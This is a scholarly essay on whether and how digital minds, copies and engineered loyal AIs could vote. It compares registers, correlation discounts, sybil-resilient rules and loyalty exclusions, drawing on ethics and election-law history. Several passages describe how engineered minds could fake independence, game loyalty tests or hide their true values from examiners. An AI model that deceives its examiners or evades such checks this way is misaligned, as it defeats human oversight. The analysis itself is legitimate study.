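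A person could not gain votes just by hiding copies. If Robo-Elon secretly runs a million copies and registers none of them, he keeps his whole vote and they get none, so his lineage still has one vote. This harms the copies but not the other voters. He gains votes only by registering a copy as a new mind with no ancestor. Officials could therefore focus on minds that claim to be new, comparing each with those already on the register and examining how its maker produced it. This would still be difficult if the mind came from a country that kept no records.

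Protecting the copies would require a much wider search. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could invisibly create, imprison or copy minds inside a private computer, and they compare the service needed to protect those minds to child protection agencies. They describe a digital inspector that would report any crime it found and then forget what it had seen. Its source code could be public so that everyone could verify how it works.

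An inspector that reported only whether a crime was taking place could check a register but not compile one, because a register must list names and ancestors. It would compare the minds on a computer with the entries for that address, report whether they matched, and forget the rest. The check would detect Robo-Elon's secret copies as a mismatch without revealing anything new about law-abiding households.

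Publishing the code would not prove that the inspector at the door was running it. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with AI systems that enforce treaties, and suggest that two parties who distrust each other could build such a system together and make it transparent to both. Rival political parties could do the same with the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that the method fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. They also warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. An inspector might be unable to tell whether a large encrypted file held family photographs or a thousand stored minds.

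The inspectors would also be digital minds, possibly millions of them, all copied from one design. If they had a claim to vote, they would all share one vote under the rule they enforced.

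## Giving less weight to votes that move together

If votes are divided by descent, Robo-Elon could still have a million loyal minds built that aren't copies of anyone. A correlation discount would cover them too, because it gives a group less weight the more its members' votes move together. A million minds that always agreed would count for about one vote, whether he had copied them or built each from scratch. If they started to disagree, their combined weight would rise.

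### How many independent votes a group contains

Suppose voters face a long series of yes-or-no questions, and each votes yes half the time. If a yes counts as +1 and a no as −1, the correlation between two voters, ρ, is the average product of their votes. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time, as they would if each voted by tossing a coin.

If the votes were independent, the total of n votes would have variance n, as in Penrose's model. Correlation adds ρ for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of voters. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average vote:

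(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent votes has variance 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters whose average would vary just as much:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians use this formula, usually associated with Leslie Kish, because interviewing ten members of one household teaches them less than interviewing ten strangers. The table applies it to a million voters.

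| Correlation between any two members | How often two members agree | Independent votes in a group of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 55% | about 10 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | about 1 |

A group's effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the group is. In a group of a million copies with a correlation of 0.01, the first hundred count as about fifty votes, and the other 999,900 add only about fifty more. Statisticians developed the effective number to judge samples, not to run elections, so using it as a voting weight only illustrates how a discount could work.

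### Square-root weights for countries

The formal research on correlated votes is about countries in a union, crowdfunding and fake accounts, not digital minds.

Penrose's coin-tossing model leads to a rule for councils in which each country's representative casts a single bloc of votes. A citizen's chance of deciding a national vote falls with the square root of the population, so someone in a country four times as large has half the chance. The larger country's representative therefore needs twice the power on the council for citizens of both countries to have equal influence. With enough countries, weights proportional to the square root of population roughly achieve this. A country of a million people would get a weight of 1,000, and one of 10,000 would get 100.

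The rule depends on citizens deciding independently, and a lineage of loyal copies is about as far from independent as a group can be. Simulations in *The Mean Voter, the Median Voter, and Welfare-Maximizing Voting Weights* support square-root weights when everyone's preferences come from the same distribution and are statistically independent. But in that case, there would be little objection to redrawing the boundaries to make every constituency the same size.

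In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) looked for the voting weights that maximise the total expected benefit to everyone in a union of countries. Their rule keeps the status quo unless the weighted votes for change reach a threshold. A country's weight is the expected difference between the number of citizens on its majority side and the number on the other. If 62% of a country's citizens favour a proposal and 38% oppose it, the difference is 24% of the population.

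One model of how a country's voting weight should vary with its population treats each country as a set of blocks. Members of a block always agree, and different blocks decide independently. The best weights are proportional to the square root of population if blocks are the same size everywhere, and to population itself if every country has the same number of blocks.

This counts against a correlation discount. A million coin-tossing citizens have an expected surplus of only about 800, because most of their preferences cancel out, while a million copies who always agree have a surplus of a million. If the copies' votes reflect their own interests, and those interests count as much as anyone else's, then maximising total benefit means giving them more weight as a bloc because they agree. The case for discounting their votes has to rest on something else, such as the power they give Robo-Elon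 or their lack of independent judgement.

### Discounts in online communities

Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin (2022) propose in *Decentralized Society* to give less weight to votes that move together in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are online groups that make decisions by voting through software on a blockchain. DAOs held more than $22 billion in total in August 2024, according to *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), so someone could profit by voting through several accounts.

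Ohlhaver and colleagues propose that accounts hold non-transferable tokens recording their owners' jobs, degrees and memberships. If a measure's supporters had many tokens in common, their votes would count for less. They argue that accounts with many shared tokens are more likely to belong to one person, and that even if they don't, their owners are more likely to share a bias or make the same mistake.

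Their worked examples use quadratic funding, a formula for distributing subsidies. It adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the result. A project receives $100 in total if one person gives $100, but $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each and the subsidy fund is large enough. The formula favors projects with broad support, but a rich donor who can pass for a hundred people can also benefit from it.

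The simplest correction adds up the contributions from people in the same group before taking the square root. In the voting version, people spend credits, and n credits buy √n votes. A million copies spending one credit each would normally have a million votes. Treated as one group, they would have 1,000. Robo-Elon would then need more than 1.6 billion copies to overcome his deficit of 40,000. The correction treats a perfectly coordinated group as one person with a lot of credits, so the group still gets more than one vote.

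Another version handles overlapping groups. It estimates a score for how much each person counts another's benefit as their own, then solves a set of equations to find a coefficient for each person. It multiplies each person's contribution by their coefficient before taking the square root. In one example, the score is 1/2 between Abdu and Belle and 1/4 between Abdu and Shou. The coefficients are 4/11 for Abdu, 9/11 for Belle and 10/11 for Shou, so Abdu, who has the most connections, loses the most. If every pair in a group of n has the same score ρ, each member's coefficient is 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is one member's share of the effective number derived above.

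Ohlhaver and colleagues present these formulas as first attempts that doubtless have vulnerabilities. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) found several in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*. The version with coefficients can sometimes absorb a person's contribution without increasing a project's funding, which in an election would be like a ballot making no difference. The simple grouping rule doesn't meet their definition of resistance to collusion. They designed a replacement that meets it, assuming the system knows exactly who belongs to which group.

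Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, has used a related rule. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, report that in its first year and a half the platform used the rule in 89% of its funding rounds and distributed just over $4 million with it. They interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds, six of whom said the old formula favoured the most popular projects too much. This shows that people will accept a correlation discount when sharing out grants, but not that they would accept one on their own right to vote.

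The same paper includes a proof that ordinary quadratic funding overspends when people care about each other's benefits. In its example, two people would benefit from one project and a third person from another. Everyone else gains nothing from either project but sympathises with the third person and donates on his behalf. As the number of these donors grows, his project takes the whole subsidy, although the other project would help twice as many people.

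Copies engineered to defer to Robo-Elon would be like these donors. Their votes would count his interests many times, and discounting them would correct this. But a copy that merely inherited his opinions may itself benefit from his policies, in which case its vote reflects an interest of its own. Both kinds of copy would vote the same way, so a measure based on votes cannot distinguish them.

Miller's *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* comes closest to the subject of digital minds. It suggests Gitcoin's rule as a framework for public decisions, including those about AI alignment, but it doesn't give AI systems a vote.

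### Rules that expect fake voters

Other researchers accept that some voters will be fakes, known as sybils, and design voting rules that make the result safe without identifying them. *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) considers a vote between a proposal and the status quo. If a fraction σ of the voters are fake, the proposal needs more than 1/2 + σ/2 of all votes to pass.

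If ten of 100 voters are fake, a proposed change needs more than 55 votes to pass. Even if all ten fakes support it, more than 45 of the 90 genuine voters must too, so the fakes cannot force a change that most genuine voters oppose. They can still make change harder by voting against it.

| Fake share of the electorate | Votes a proposal must exceed | Genuine support it must exceed if every fake votes no |
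|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| One third | 66.7% | 100%, which is impossible |

Once a third of the voters are fake, they can block everything. This assumes that every genuine voter takes part. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) allow for abstention by adding imaginary votes for the status quo. If fakes make up a fraction σ of the electorate and genuine voters who stay at home make up a fraction μ, genuine voters can both prevent and bring about change only when 3σ + 2μ < 1. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule does better. If μ is 40%, fakes must make up less than about 7% of the electorate. If the people at home have the same opinions as those who vote, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, and the limit rises to 20%.

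If officials applied the first rule to Robo-Elon's 40,001 copies in an electorate of 1,040,001, a challenger would need more than 540,001 votes to win. Robo-Elon's party, with 520,001 votes, could not win from opposition. But if it already held office, the other side's 520,000 votes could not remove it, even though it had lost among the original voters. With 500,000 copies, the party could never be removed. The rule works better for referendums than for elections, because treating the incumbent as the status quo favors whichever party took office first.

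These results depend on favouring the status quo. Shahaf and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Vincent Conitzer and others that, if the status quo has no special role, the only rule that gives nobody a reason to create fakes is to accept a unanimous choice and otherwise pick a winner at random.

Officials can estimate σ by sampling some voters and checking whether they are real. A register could give a more accurate count of copies, but to use that count as σ, officials would have to class the copies as fakes. The theorems measure success by what the genuine voters want, because a sybil is an extra account with no new person behind it. Applying the rule to copies with a claim to citizenship would therefore assume that their wishes don't count, when a voting rule is supposed to settle whether they do.

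### Finding out who votes alike

A correlation discount avoids that assumption, but officials would have to measure ρ. One election is not enough, because two strangers agree about half the time by chance. To discover unknown groups, officials would need to link ballots to voters over many elections, which would end the secret ballot. Even if software calculated the weights without showing anyone the ballots, the weights could reveal how people voted. If one copy's weight rose while the others' stayed the same, Robo-Elon could guess that that copy had stopped voting with the others.

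Officials could estimate the correlation within a known group from its published totals, since a group whose members vote together swings more from one question to the next. But someone would have to draw up the groups first, and the number of votes counted depends heavily on where the boundaries fall. At ρ = 0.05, a group of 200,000 counts as about twenty votes. If the same people are divided into a hundred groups of 2,000 that officials treat as separate, they count as nearly 2,000 votes.

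Using people's memberships instead of their ballots to judge which votes move together would give people a reason to hide their memberships or not to join groups. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, because exposure would deter people from belonging. Ohlhaver and colleagues leave open how much their discounts conflict with privacy, and how people would change the tokens they collect in response. Robo-Elon, for example, could enrol each copy in a different club to avoid the discount.

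Officials might also examine copies' minds directly and give them full votes only if they differed by some percentage. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of ems dismissed this as too easy to hack, because Robo-Elon could change his copies' taste in music until they passed. Testing only their political opinions would be harder to evade, but another participant replied that if a government prescribes how copies must differ from their original so that they vote differently, it might as well skip the vote and choose the policy itself. A third warned that a mind might learn to give a typical citizen's answers while hiding quite different values.

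Copies could also disguise their votes. The usual correlation measures whether voters depart from their own averages at the same time, not how high those averages are. Suppose each of a million copies privately rolls dice so that it votes for Robo-Elon's party three times in four. Their departures are independent, so ρ is 0, the copies keep all million votes, and his party gains a margin of about 500,000.

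Officials could catch this by scoring agreement directly, on questions that divide other voters evenly. Two of these copies would agree 62.5% of the time, for a ρ of 0.25, and the million copies together would count as about four votes. Robo-Elon would do best by making them barely loyal, with each supporting him 50.05% of the time. They would then count as 500,000 votes and give him a margin of 500. For a margin of 40,000, he would need about 6.4 billion copies, so a discount based on accurate scores would stop him.

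But the scores would have to come from past votes, and he could exploit the delay. His copies could vote at random in every election for ten years to appear independent, then all vote for him in the eleventh year. The random votes would do him little harm, since they cancel out. He could also use copies to reduce his opponents' weight. If the rule discounts every pair of voters who agree, a million copies that imitate his opponents on minor questions will make those opponents look like part of a huge bloc.

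### Churches, parties and minorities

Suppose a close-knit church has 200,000 human members, and any two members' votes have a correlation of 0.05. Together they would count as about twenty votes, or one vote for every 10,000 members, even though two members would agree only 52.5% of the time. The correlation could be this high if the church typically split 61 to 39 on questions that divided everyone else evenly. A member who left and voted independently would have 10,000 times as much voting power as before, but one who stayed and disagreed with the others would still be discounted unless officials scored her separately.

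Political parties would fare even worse. Before any copying, Robo-Elon's side had 480,000 votes and the other side had 520,000. If all these people always voted with their own side, each side would count as one vote and the election would be a tie. 900,000 such voters would also tie with 100,000, so a rule meant to protect majorities from Robo-Elon would stop them from winning.

The rule would also sharply reduce the voting power of minorities who vote together because others have mistreated them. More than four-fifths of Black voters have supported the Democratic candidate in recent American presidential elections. If votes were scored by agreement, a group that divided more than 80 to 20 would count as fewer than three votes, even if it had millions of members. American law, by contrast, has treated such cohesion as part of the case for protecting a minority's votes. In *Thornburg v. Gingles*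 (1986), the Supreme Court required minority voters who said that district lines diluted their votes to show that they were politically cohesive.

A formula also cannot exempt people who cooperate for good reasons. Miller and colleagues point out that "good" natural coordination and "bad" planned coordination are mathematically the same. Gitcoin's *wtf is cluster matching qf* discusses four employees who support their company's project. They are real people who have done nothing wrong, but the platform might still give them less funding than four unconnected donors. A smaller grant is easier to accept than a smaller vote, because nobody is entitled to an equal share of Gitcoin's subsidy.

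### Applying the discount only to copies

A legislature could protect the church by exempting humans from the discount. It would then need a register of which minds were copied from which to know whose votes to discount, and Robo-Elon could again avoid the rule by creating new minds that were not copies of anyone. The discount would still be better than dividing a single vote among a group of copies, because the group would gain weight as its members diverged. A thousand copies who had lived apart for twenty years would count as about 500 votes if the correlation between their votes had fallen to 0.001.

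If those copies were only as cohesive as the church, with a correlation of 0.05, they would count as about twenty votes, while a thousand church members would have a thousand. Yet the members of each group would agree among themselves equally often and live under the same laws, differing only in how they came to exist. Counting their votes differently is hard to reconcile with equal moral status for minds that differ only in origin. The legislature would need to justify the difference by something other than how often the copies agree.

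It could try to treat both groups alike by tolerating as much agreement among copies as it finds in ordinary human groups. A lineage would keep all its votes if the correlation between them was 0.05 or less. But if Robo-Elon's million copies divided 61 to 39 in his favour, they would meet this standard and give him a margin of about 220,000 votes. The church's agreement is tolerable because the church grows slowly, by persuading people or raising children. Robo-Elon can add another million members whenever he likes, and the correlation between votes doesn't measure how quickly a group can grow.

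## Denying votes to minds built to be loyal

The last of the four remedies would deny the vote to any mind designed never to want to disagree with its principal, however few such minds there were. A correlation discount depends only on how often voters agree, so it treats a church and a lineage alike if their members agree equally often. This remedy depends on why they agree. Members of a church can quarrel with their minister and leave, but a mind designed this way would never want to disagree with its principal.

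Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, imagine a robot butler called Robo-Jeeves, who exists only to please whoever is logged in as his owner and endorses all of the owner's political views. If Robo-Jeeves could vote, his owner would in effect have two votes. If the owner sold him to a supporter of the other party the day before an election, his vote would change sides. Someone who guessed the password could also take control of his vote.

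Robo-Jeeves is the strongest case for exclusion. A vote should express the voter's own judgement, and he has no political judgement apart from his owner's, so counting his ballot counts the owner's judgement twice. The vote wouldn't protect him either. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that in an emergency the master is likely to own the life vest. If a bill required a second life vest for the butler and the owner disliked the expense, Robo-Jeeves would vote against it.

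### Voters with "no will of their own"

People once used a similar argument to keep the poor from voting. In *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), the jurist William Blackstone explained that English law required voters to own property in order to exclude people so poor that they were thought "to have no will of their own". They would be tempted to give their votes to whoever had influence over them, and a rich or cunning man would then have too large a share in elections. But he wrote that if every man were likely to vote freely, every member of the community should have a vote, however poor.

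When Parliament set the forty-shilling qualification for county voters in the fifteenth century, that yearly income could buy the necessities of life, so a man who had it could displease a patron and still support himself. Blackstone estimated that the same security required about twenty pounds a year in his own time, ten times as much. The qualification was still forty shillings, so it no longer measured independence very well.

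Even some radicals accepted the argument. In October 1647, during the English Civil Wars, soldiers and officers of Parliament's army debated the franchise at Putney with the Levellers, who wanted far more men to vote. The Leveller Maximilian Petty agreed that servants, apprentices and people living on alms should not vote, because they depended on other men's will and would be afraid to displease them. He added that servants and apprentices were already included in their masters, much as James Mill later claimed that wives were included in their husbands.

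At the American Constitutional Convention in 1787, John Dickinson called landowners the best guardians of liberty and wanted only them to vote, according to the notes in *Qualifications of Suffrage (August 7, 10)*. Gouverneur Morris agreed, predicting that people without property would sell their votes to the rich. He argued that when a man does not vote freely, his vote represents whoever dictates it. By the same reasoning, Robo-Jeeves's vote would represent his owner.

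### Why the secret ballot does not help

Petty's servants had their own opinions but were afraid to act on them. Secret voting let people like them vote as they wished. A tenant could promise his landlord a vote and then mark the paper for the other candidate. The landlord couldn't find out, so threats and bribes were much less useful to him.

Chile provides some evidence of this. Before 1958 each party there printed its own ballots, so a landlord could see which one a farm worker was carrying. The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that right-wing parties did better in places with many workers living on large estates. This advantage disappeared after the state introduced a single official ballot that year, evidently because the workers already had views of their own and could now vote for them in secret.

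A secret ballot protects voters from threats, but Robo-Jeeves would vote for his owner's candidate without being threatened, because he is built to be loyal. Secrecy would even help the owner by keeping officials from seeing that a thousand robot butlers had all voted the same way.

A secret ballot might also fail to protect digital minds who have their own opinions. If Robo-Elon owns the computer that a voter runs on, he could read her memory of voting, or duplicate her and question the duplicate. The ballot could protect a voter who fears him only if her hardware were secure.

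### Is it wrong to design a loyal mind?

Schwitzgebel and Garza think nobody should build Robo-Jeeves. They propose that any AI with human-like moral status should properly appreciate its own worth. If it can reflect on its values as humans do, it should also have enough time and experience to explore other values and possibly change its own. They are replying partly to the philosopher Steve Petersen, who argues that creating willing servants is not wrong if the servants enjoy the work and would still want it after careful reflection.

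Schwitzgebel and Garza's main objection is that Robo-Jeeves's desires depend entirely on his owner's. If the owner changes his mind for no good reason, Robo-Jeeves must too. If the owner dies, Robo-Jeeves needs a new set of purposes, whereas the owner would keep most of his own if Robo-Jeeves died. They think this dependence is incompatible with Robo-Jeeves seriously and independently considering what to value.

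In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers a hard case in which the servants are happy, never have to do anything immoral and could leave whenever they liked. He still thinks that designing them impairs their autonomy, or capacity to govern themselves, because all their desires come from someone else's. Such a servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room, and it would presumably vote for a tax cut because a human wants lower taxes.

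Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing AIs with specific motivations is not generally wrong, though particular ways of doing it may be. They propose that minds able to evaluate their own creation should be likely to approve of having been created. Robo-Jeeves would approve enthusiastically, but the pair's warning about the consent of compliant copies also applies to engineered consent.

Bales and Petersen partly agree. Bales accepts some designed motives, since all human desires have outside causes too. He suspects that a mind can remain autonomous if its makers choose its goals for its own good and leave it substantial freedom in pursuing them. He and Petersen disagree most clearly about a happy servant who endorses the values he was given. Petersen would see nothing wrong with creating such a servant, while Bales thinks the maker wrongs the servant by treating him as a tool.

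Neither answer gives a strong reason to deny Robo-Jeeves the vote. If his maker wronged him, losing the vote would wrong him further, and if his maker did nothing wrong, his origin is a poor objection to him as a citizen. Bales explicitly discusses only whether to create such servants, not how to treat them once they exist.

Bales also discusses Thomas Hill's example of a wife who always puts her husband's wishes before her own. She would keep her vote, as would a man who always votes as his wife tells him to, so the case for excluding Robo-Jeeves has to depend on how many copies of him an owner could order.

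### Where design ends and upbringing begins

Schwitzgebel and Garza describe two conscious space probes that choose to fly into the Sun to collect scientific data. Sun Probe's makers built this wish into it before its first thought. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways of living and becomes a solar scientist. By the time they launch, the two may be identical except for their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own, because it had a chance to choose something else.

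An official who examined the two probes might find that only their memories differed, and a designer could install false memories, so the law would need trustworthy records of how each mind developed. Even complete records would leave hard cases, because human parents also choose schools and churches in the hope that their children will share their values.

Bales considers two ways to separate acceptable influence from the kind that impairs autonomy. Under the first, which he takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, influence impairs a mind's autonomy if its makers gave it deep desires that it is practically unable to shed. Under the second, which Bales prefers, influence impairs autonomy if the makers showed a lack of respect for the mind's agency, for example by directing all of its desires toward satisfying theirs. Robo-Jeeves's autonomy is impaired under both tests.

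But a designer could leave a mind free in everything except politics. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine AI soldiers who are funny and compassionate and look forward to seeing their loved ones after the war, but who will always throw themselves on a grenade to save a human. Someone could also build a voter who has her own friends, tastes and career but always wants Robo-Elon's party to govern. Bales accepts that humans can be autonomous even though they can't shed a few desires, such as wanting food and warmth, because they have so many others. By that standard, this voter may be autonomous too, even though her vote is predictable.

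Robo-Elon may not need to design minds that share his opinions, because his exact duplicates would already share them. He could also let a thousand minds grow up freely, find one who sincerely supports his party, and copy her.

| Mind | Did someone design its politics? | Would it follow its principal to another party? |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Jeeves | Yes | Yes |
| A mind built to support one party | Yes | No |
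| An exact duplicate of Robo-Elon | No | Not automatically |
| A copy of a freely raised supporter | No | Not automatically |

All four would add to his party's vote, but a ban on engineered loyalty covers only Robo-Jeeves and the built partisan. A legislature would need another rule for the million duplicates in Schwitzgebel's original example. It could extend the ban to any mind copied for its politics, but officials would then have to prove the maker's motive, and a couple who have a large family to strengthen their church have a similar motive.

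### Testing for independence

Someone also has to establish that a particular mind is loyal. An examiner could tell Robo-Jeeves that his owner has changed parties and see whether he changes too. This test would detect minds that defer to a person, but not those built to support a party.

Robo-Elon could prepare for any test by trying it on copies in private. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let people experiment on a mind to find its psychological weaknesses. Robo-Elon could run the same kind of experiments to learn which designs pass the test.

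Suppose a test rejects 95% of engineered minds. If each result were independent of the others, Robo-Elon would need to submit about 800,000 minds to get 40,001 of them onto the register. But minds with the same design would tend to give the same answers, so once he found one that passed, he could probably register copies of it. If the test also wrongly rejected 5% of independent minds, 5,000 out of every 100,000 of these citizens would lose their votes.

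Lawmakers might also exclude a group simply because they dislike how it will vote. The leading American case on this is *Carrington v. Rash* (1965). Texas allowed members of the armed forces to vote only in the county where they had lived when they enlisted. Herbert Carrington, an army sergeant who had enlisted in Alabama, moved to El Paso in 1962 and intended to make it his permanent home. The rule barred him from voting there while he was in the army.

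Texas feared that soldiers would outvote civilians in small communities, and that they would reject local borrowing and keep property taxes low because they had no interest in the area's future. The US Supreme Court accepted that a state could require voters to be genuine residents, but it held that the Constitution does not permit "fencing out" part of the population "because of the way they may vote".

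A defender of exclusion could reply that Texas objected to what the soldiers wanted, whereas a legislature excluding loyal minds would object that their votes express someone else's wishes. Soldiers take orders from one commander but form their own political opinions. This reply works well for Robo-Jeeves but less well for the mind built to support one party, who holds her opinions as sincerely as many human partisans do. The legislature would be excluding her largely because it knew how she would vote. Its motives could be tested by checking whether it also excluded loyal minds whose principals supported the government.

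American literacy tests show what can happen when officials decide who is fit to vote. In the South, white registrars used these tests to turn away Black applicants. The Supreme Court upheld North Carolina's test in 1959, though it acknowledged that officials could use a test "fair on its face" to perpetuate discrimination. Congress later banned such tests nationwide, and the Court upheld the ban in *Oregon v. Mitchell* (1970).

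A test of independence would be easier to abuse than a literacy test because it would have no right answers. An examiner could take criticism of the opposition as a sign of free thought and criticism of the government as a sign of programming. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that governments might coerce minds into loyalty to the existing authorities. Such a government could then certify its own loyal minds as independent.

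### The Irish forty-shilling freeholders

Irish landlords in the early nineteenth century had many dependent voters. Catholics in Ireland gained the vote in 1793, with the same forty-shilling freehold qualification as in English counties. A lease for a named person's lifetime counted as freehold, so a landlord could create voters by granting such leases to his tenants. Many landlords did, and expected the tenants to support their candidates at the public poll.

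In the 1826 general election, tenants in Waterford and several other counties voted against the wishes of their landlords, who could see how they voted and could evict them. Two years later, voters in County Clare did the same, electing Daniel O'Connell, the leader of the campaign to let Catholics sit in Parliament, by 2,057 votes to 982.

In 1829, Parliament allowed Catholics to sit as members. On the same day, it raised the property qualification for voting in Irish counties from forty shillings to ten pounds, which cut the electorate from about 216,000 to 37,000. Many of those who lost the vote had recently shown that they could vote independently.

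Robert Peel, the minister who led the reform in the House of Commons, argued that the landlords had lost control of their tenants' votes to the priests. On this view, tenants who obeyed their landlords were dependent on them, and tenants who disobeyed were dependent on the priests. A digital mind could have the same difficulty proving her independence. If she votes with her principal, examiners can call her loyal to him, and if she stops, they can suspect that a rival has reprogrammed her.

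The Irish tenants' revolt is only limited reassurance about Robo-Elon's voters, because a mind engineered to be loyal may never want anything other than what he wants. Landlords relied on fear and habit, and their tenants wanted something else enough to risk eviction.

### Who pays for the exclusion

Even a perfectly accurate test would take the vote from Robo-Jeeves because of a choice his maker made. Schwitzgebel and Garza say we should blame the creators of a similarly servile being, not the being itself, for its lack of self-respect. Denying Robo-Jeeves the vote would reduce what his maker can gain from him, but it would do nothing to fulfil the special duties that, by the argument of *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, his maker has to him.

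A legislature could penalise the maker instead. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if groups of minds were so willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal that personal punishment would not deter them, the law might have to target the group's goals or the minds' creators. For engineered voters, a court could fine the principal or transfer the hardware to the minds that run on it. But a principal who won the election might control the government by the time his case came to trial, and a foreign principal might never appear in court.

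Denying loyal minds the vote could also encourage employers to build them. Suppose a company can make two equally skilled workers, one free to choose her values and one engineered to be loyal. Only the free worker could ever vote for a minimum wage or for the right to leave her job. Bales already expects people to be tempted by willing servants because they would not need to pay such servants fairly. Denying these servants the vote would give their makers another advantage.

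### Voteless copies and legislative seats

Robo-Elon could gain power from copies who never vote. Many countries allot legislative seats to regions by population, and the count usually includes residents who can't vote. If he made his copies just before a census, as in Schwitzgebel's example, the region where they live could gain seats.

Suppose a country of a million people has 100 seats, 20 of them in a region of 200,000 people. Robo-Elon's party holds all 20 of those seats and 28 of the 80 elsewhere (35%), for a total of 48. Robo-Elon then houses voteless copies in the region, and everyone else votes as before.

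| Voteless copies in the region | Region's seats | Seats elsewhere | His party's seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 48 |
| 67,000 | 25 | 75 | 51 |
| 200,000 | 33 | 67 | 56 |

With 67,000 copies, his party has a majority. The copies help his party win even if they all oppose him, because the region's existing voters choose the extra legislators.

Slaveholding states gained power in a similar way. The US Constitution originally allotted seats in the House of Representatives by adding three-fifths of a state's enslaved people to its free population. In the 1790 census, Virginia had about 455,000 free people and 293,000 enslaved people. Pennsylvania had about 431,000 free people and fewer than 4,000 enslaved people. With one seat for every 33,000 people counted this way, Virginia got 19 seats and Pennsylvania got 13.

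If Congress had counted only free people, each state would have had 13 seats. If it had counted enslaved people in full, Virginia would have had 22. Enslaved people could not vote, so counting more of them would have given more power to their enslavers.

A country could avoid this by basing seats on the number of eligible voters, but areas with many children or immigrants would also lose representation. The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, has a narrower remedy. If a state denies the vote to adult male citizens, except for rebellion or other crimes, it is supposed to lose representation in proportion. Congress has never enforced it. A similar rule for digital minds would keep Robo-Elon's region from gaining seats through voteless copies, though the copies would still be unable to vote.

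### A vote once independence is shown

A milder rule would presume that an engineered mind is loyal but let the mind prove otherwise. *Carrington* offers some support for this. In *Harper v. Virginia Board of Elections* (1966), which struck down a poll tax, the Supreme Court quoted its earlier objection that Texas forbade a soldier "ever to controvert the presumption of non-residence". Texas could ask Carrington to prove that he lived in El Paso, but it had to consider his evidence.

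Officials could require a mind to prove its independence by disagreeing with its principal. But this test would exclude minds that thought carefully and still agreed, and reward those that pretended to disagree. A principal could also evade it by designing his minds to disagree with him about everything except how to vote in the next election.

Officials could instead examine the conditions in which a mind lives. A mind might qualify after several years in which it controlled its own hardware, nobody else could edit it or switch it off, and it could meet people and ideas that its maker had not chosen. This would follow Schwitzgebel and Garza's proposal that minds should have a chance to explore other values. Officials would not need to ask about the mind's politics, so the test would be harder to use against opponents. The forty-shilling rule was similar when Parliament introduced it, since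 it checked whether a voter could support himself and ignored his opinions.

These conditions are harder for a principal to meet than an ordinary waiting period. Robo-Elon would have to free his minds years before election day, rather than keep them paused or under his control until then, and risk losing their support. Those years might be enough for a mind like Emma, whose maker edited her values but could no longer correct her, to form different values.

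But years of freedom, like an ordinary waiting period, would not change the vote of a mind that cannot give up its loyalty. To exclude such minds, officials would have to find out whether each one could change its opinions. This may become possible, since Bostrom and Shulman expect people to eventually be able to inspect the motivations of AIs.

If inspectors found a fixed loyalty, they could offer to make it changeable without removing it, so that the mind could decide for itself whether to remain loyal. This would be much fairer than permanently excluding it from voting. But altering someone's deepest motives would normally require consent, and Robo-Jeeves would consent only if his owner wanted him to.

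## The same election under each rule

Robo-Elon's side has 480,000 votes and the other side has 520,000. He then adds 100,000 digital minds to the electorate. The table shows his side's margin under each rule, and a plus sign means his side wins.

In "New copies," he has just made 100,000 duplicates of himself, and they all vote as he does. In "Twenty years on," the copies have lived apart for two decades and half of them oppose him, while the other million votes split as before. In "New loyal minds," instead of copying himself, he orders 100,000 separate minds, each designed to support his party.

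| Rule | New copies | Twenty years on | New loyal minds | Who has less than a full vote | What officials must verify | How he evades it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +60,000 | −40,000 | +60,000 | Nobody | That each voter exists and votes once | He has no need to |
| Seven-year wait for copies | −40,000 at once, +60,000 after seven years | −40,000 | +60,000 | Copies less than seven years old | When each copy began | Makes the copies early |
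| Divided vote | −40,000 | −40,001 | +60,000 | He and all his copies, permanently | Which mind each copy came from | Builds minds with no ancestor |
| Correlation discount, ρ = 0.99 | −39,999 | −40,000 | −39,999 | Digital minds that vote alike | How often they agree, and who belongs in which group | Has them fake disagreement, or spreads them over many groups |
| Correlation discount, ρ = 0.1 | −39,990 | −40,000 | −39,990 | The same minds | The same facts | The same ways |
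| No vote for minds built to be loyal | +60,000 | −40,000 | −40,000 | Minds that officials judge loyal, permanently | How each mind came by its politics | Copies himself or a sincere supporter |

The discount here applies only to digital minds and assumes that officials treat all 100,000 as one group. The group counts as one vote at ρ = 0.99 and as ten at ρ = 0.1, so Robo-Elon gains only nine votes even from a large fall in the correlation.

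Dividing the vote stops only the duplicates. Excluding loyal minds stops the new minds, and it would also stop the duplicates if he had engineered loyalty into them, in which case he would lose by 40,000 votes. The waiting period would also delay the new minds if it covered every new digital mind and not just copies.

Twenty years later, Robo-Elon loses by about 40,000 votes under every rule, including no remedy, but under a divided vote 100,001 people still share one vote.

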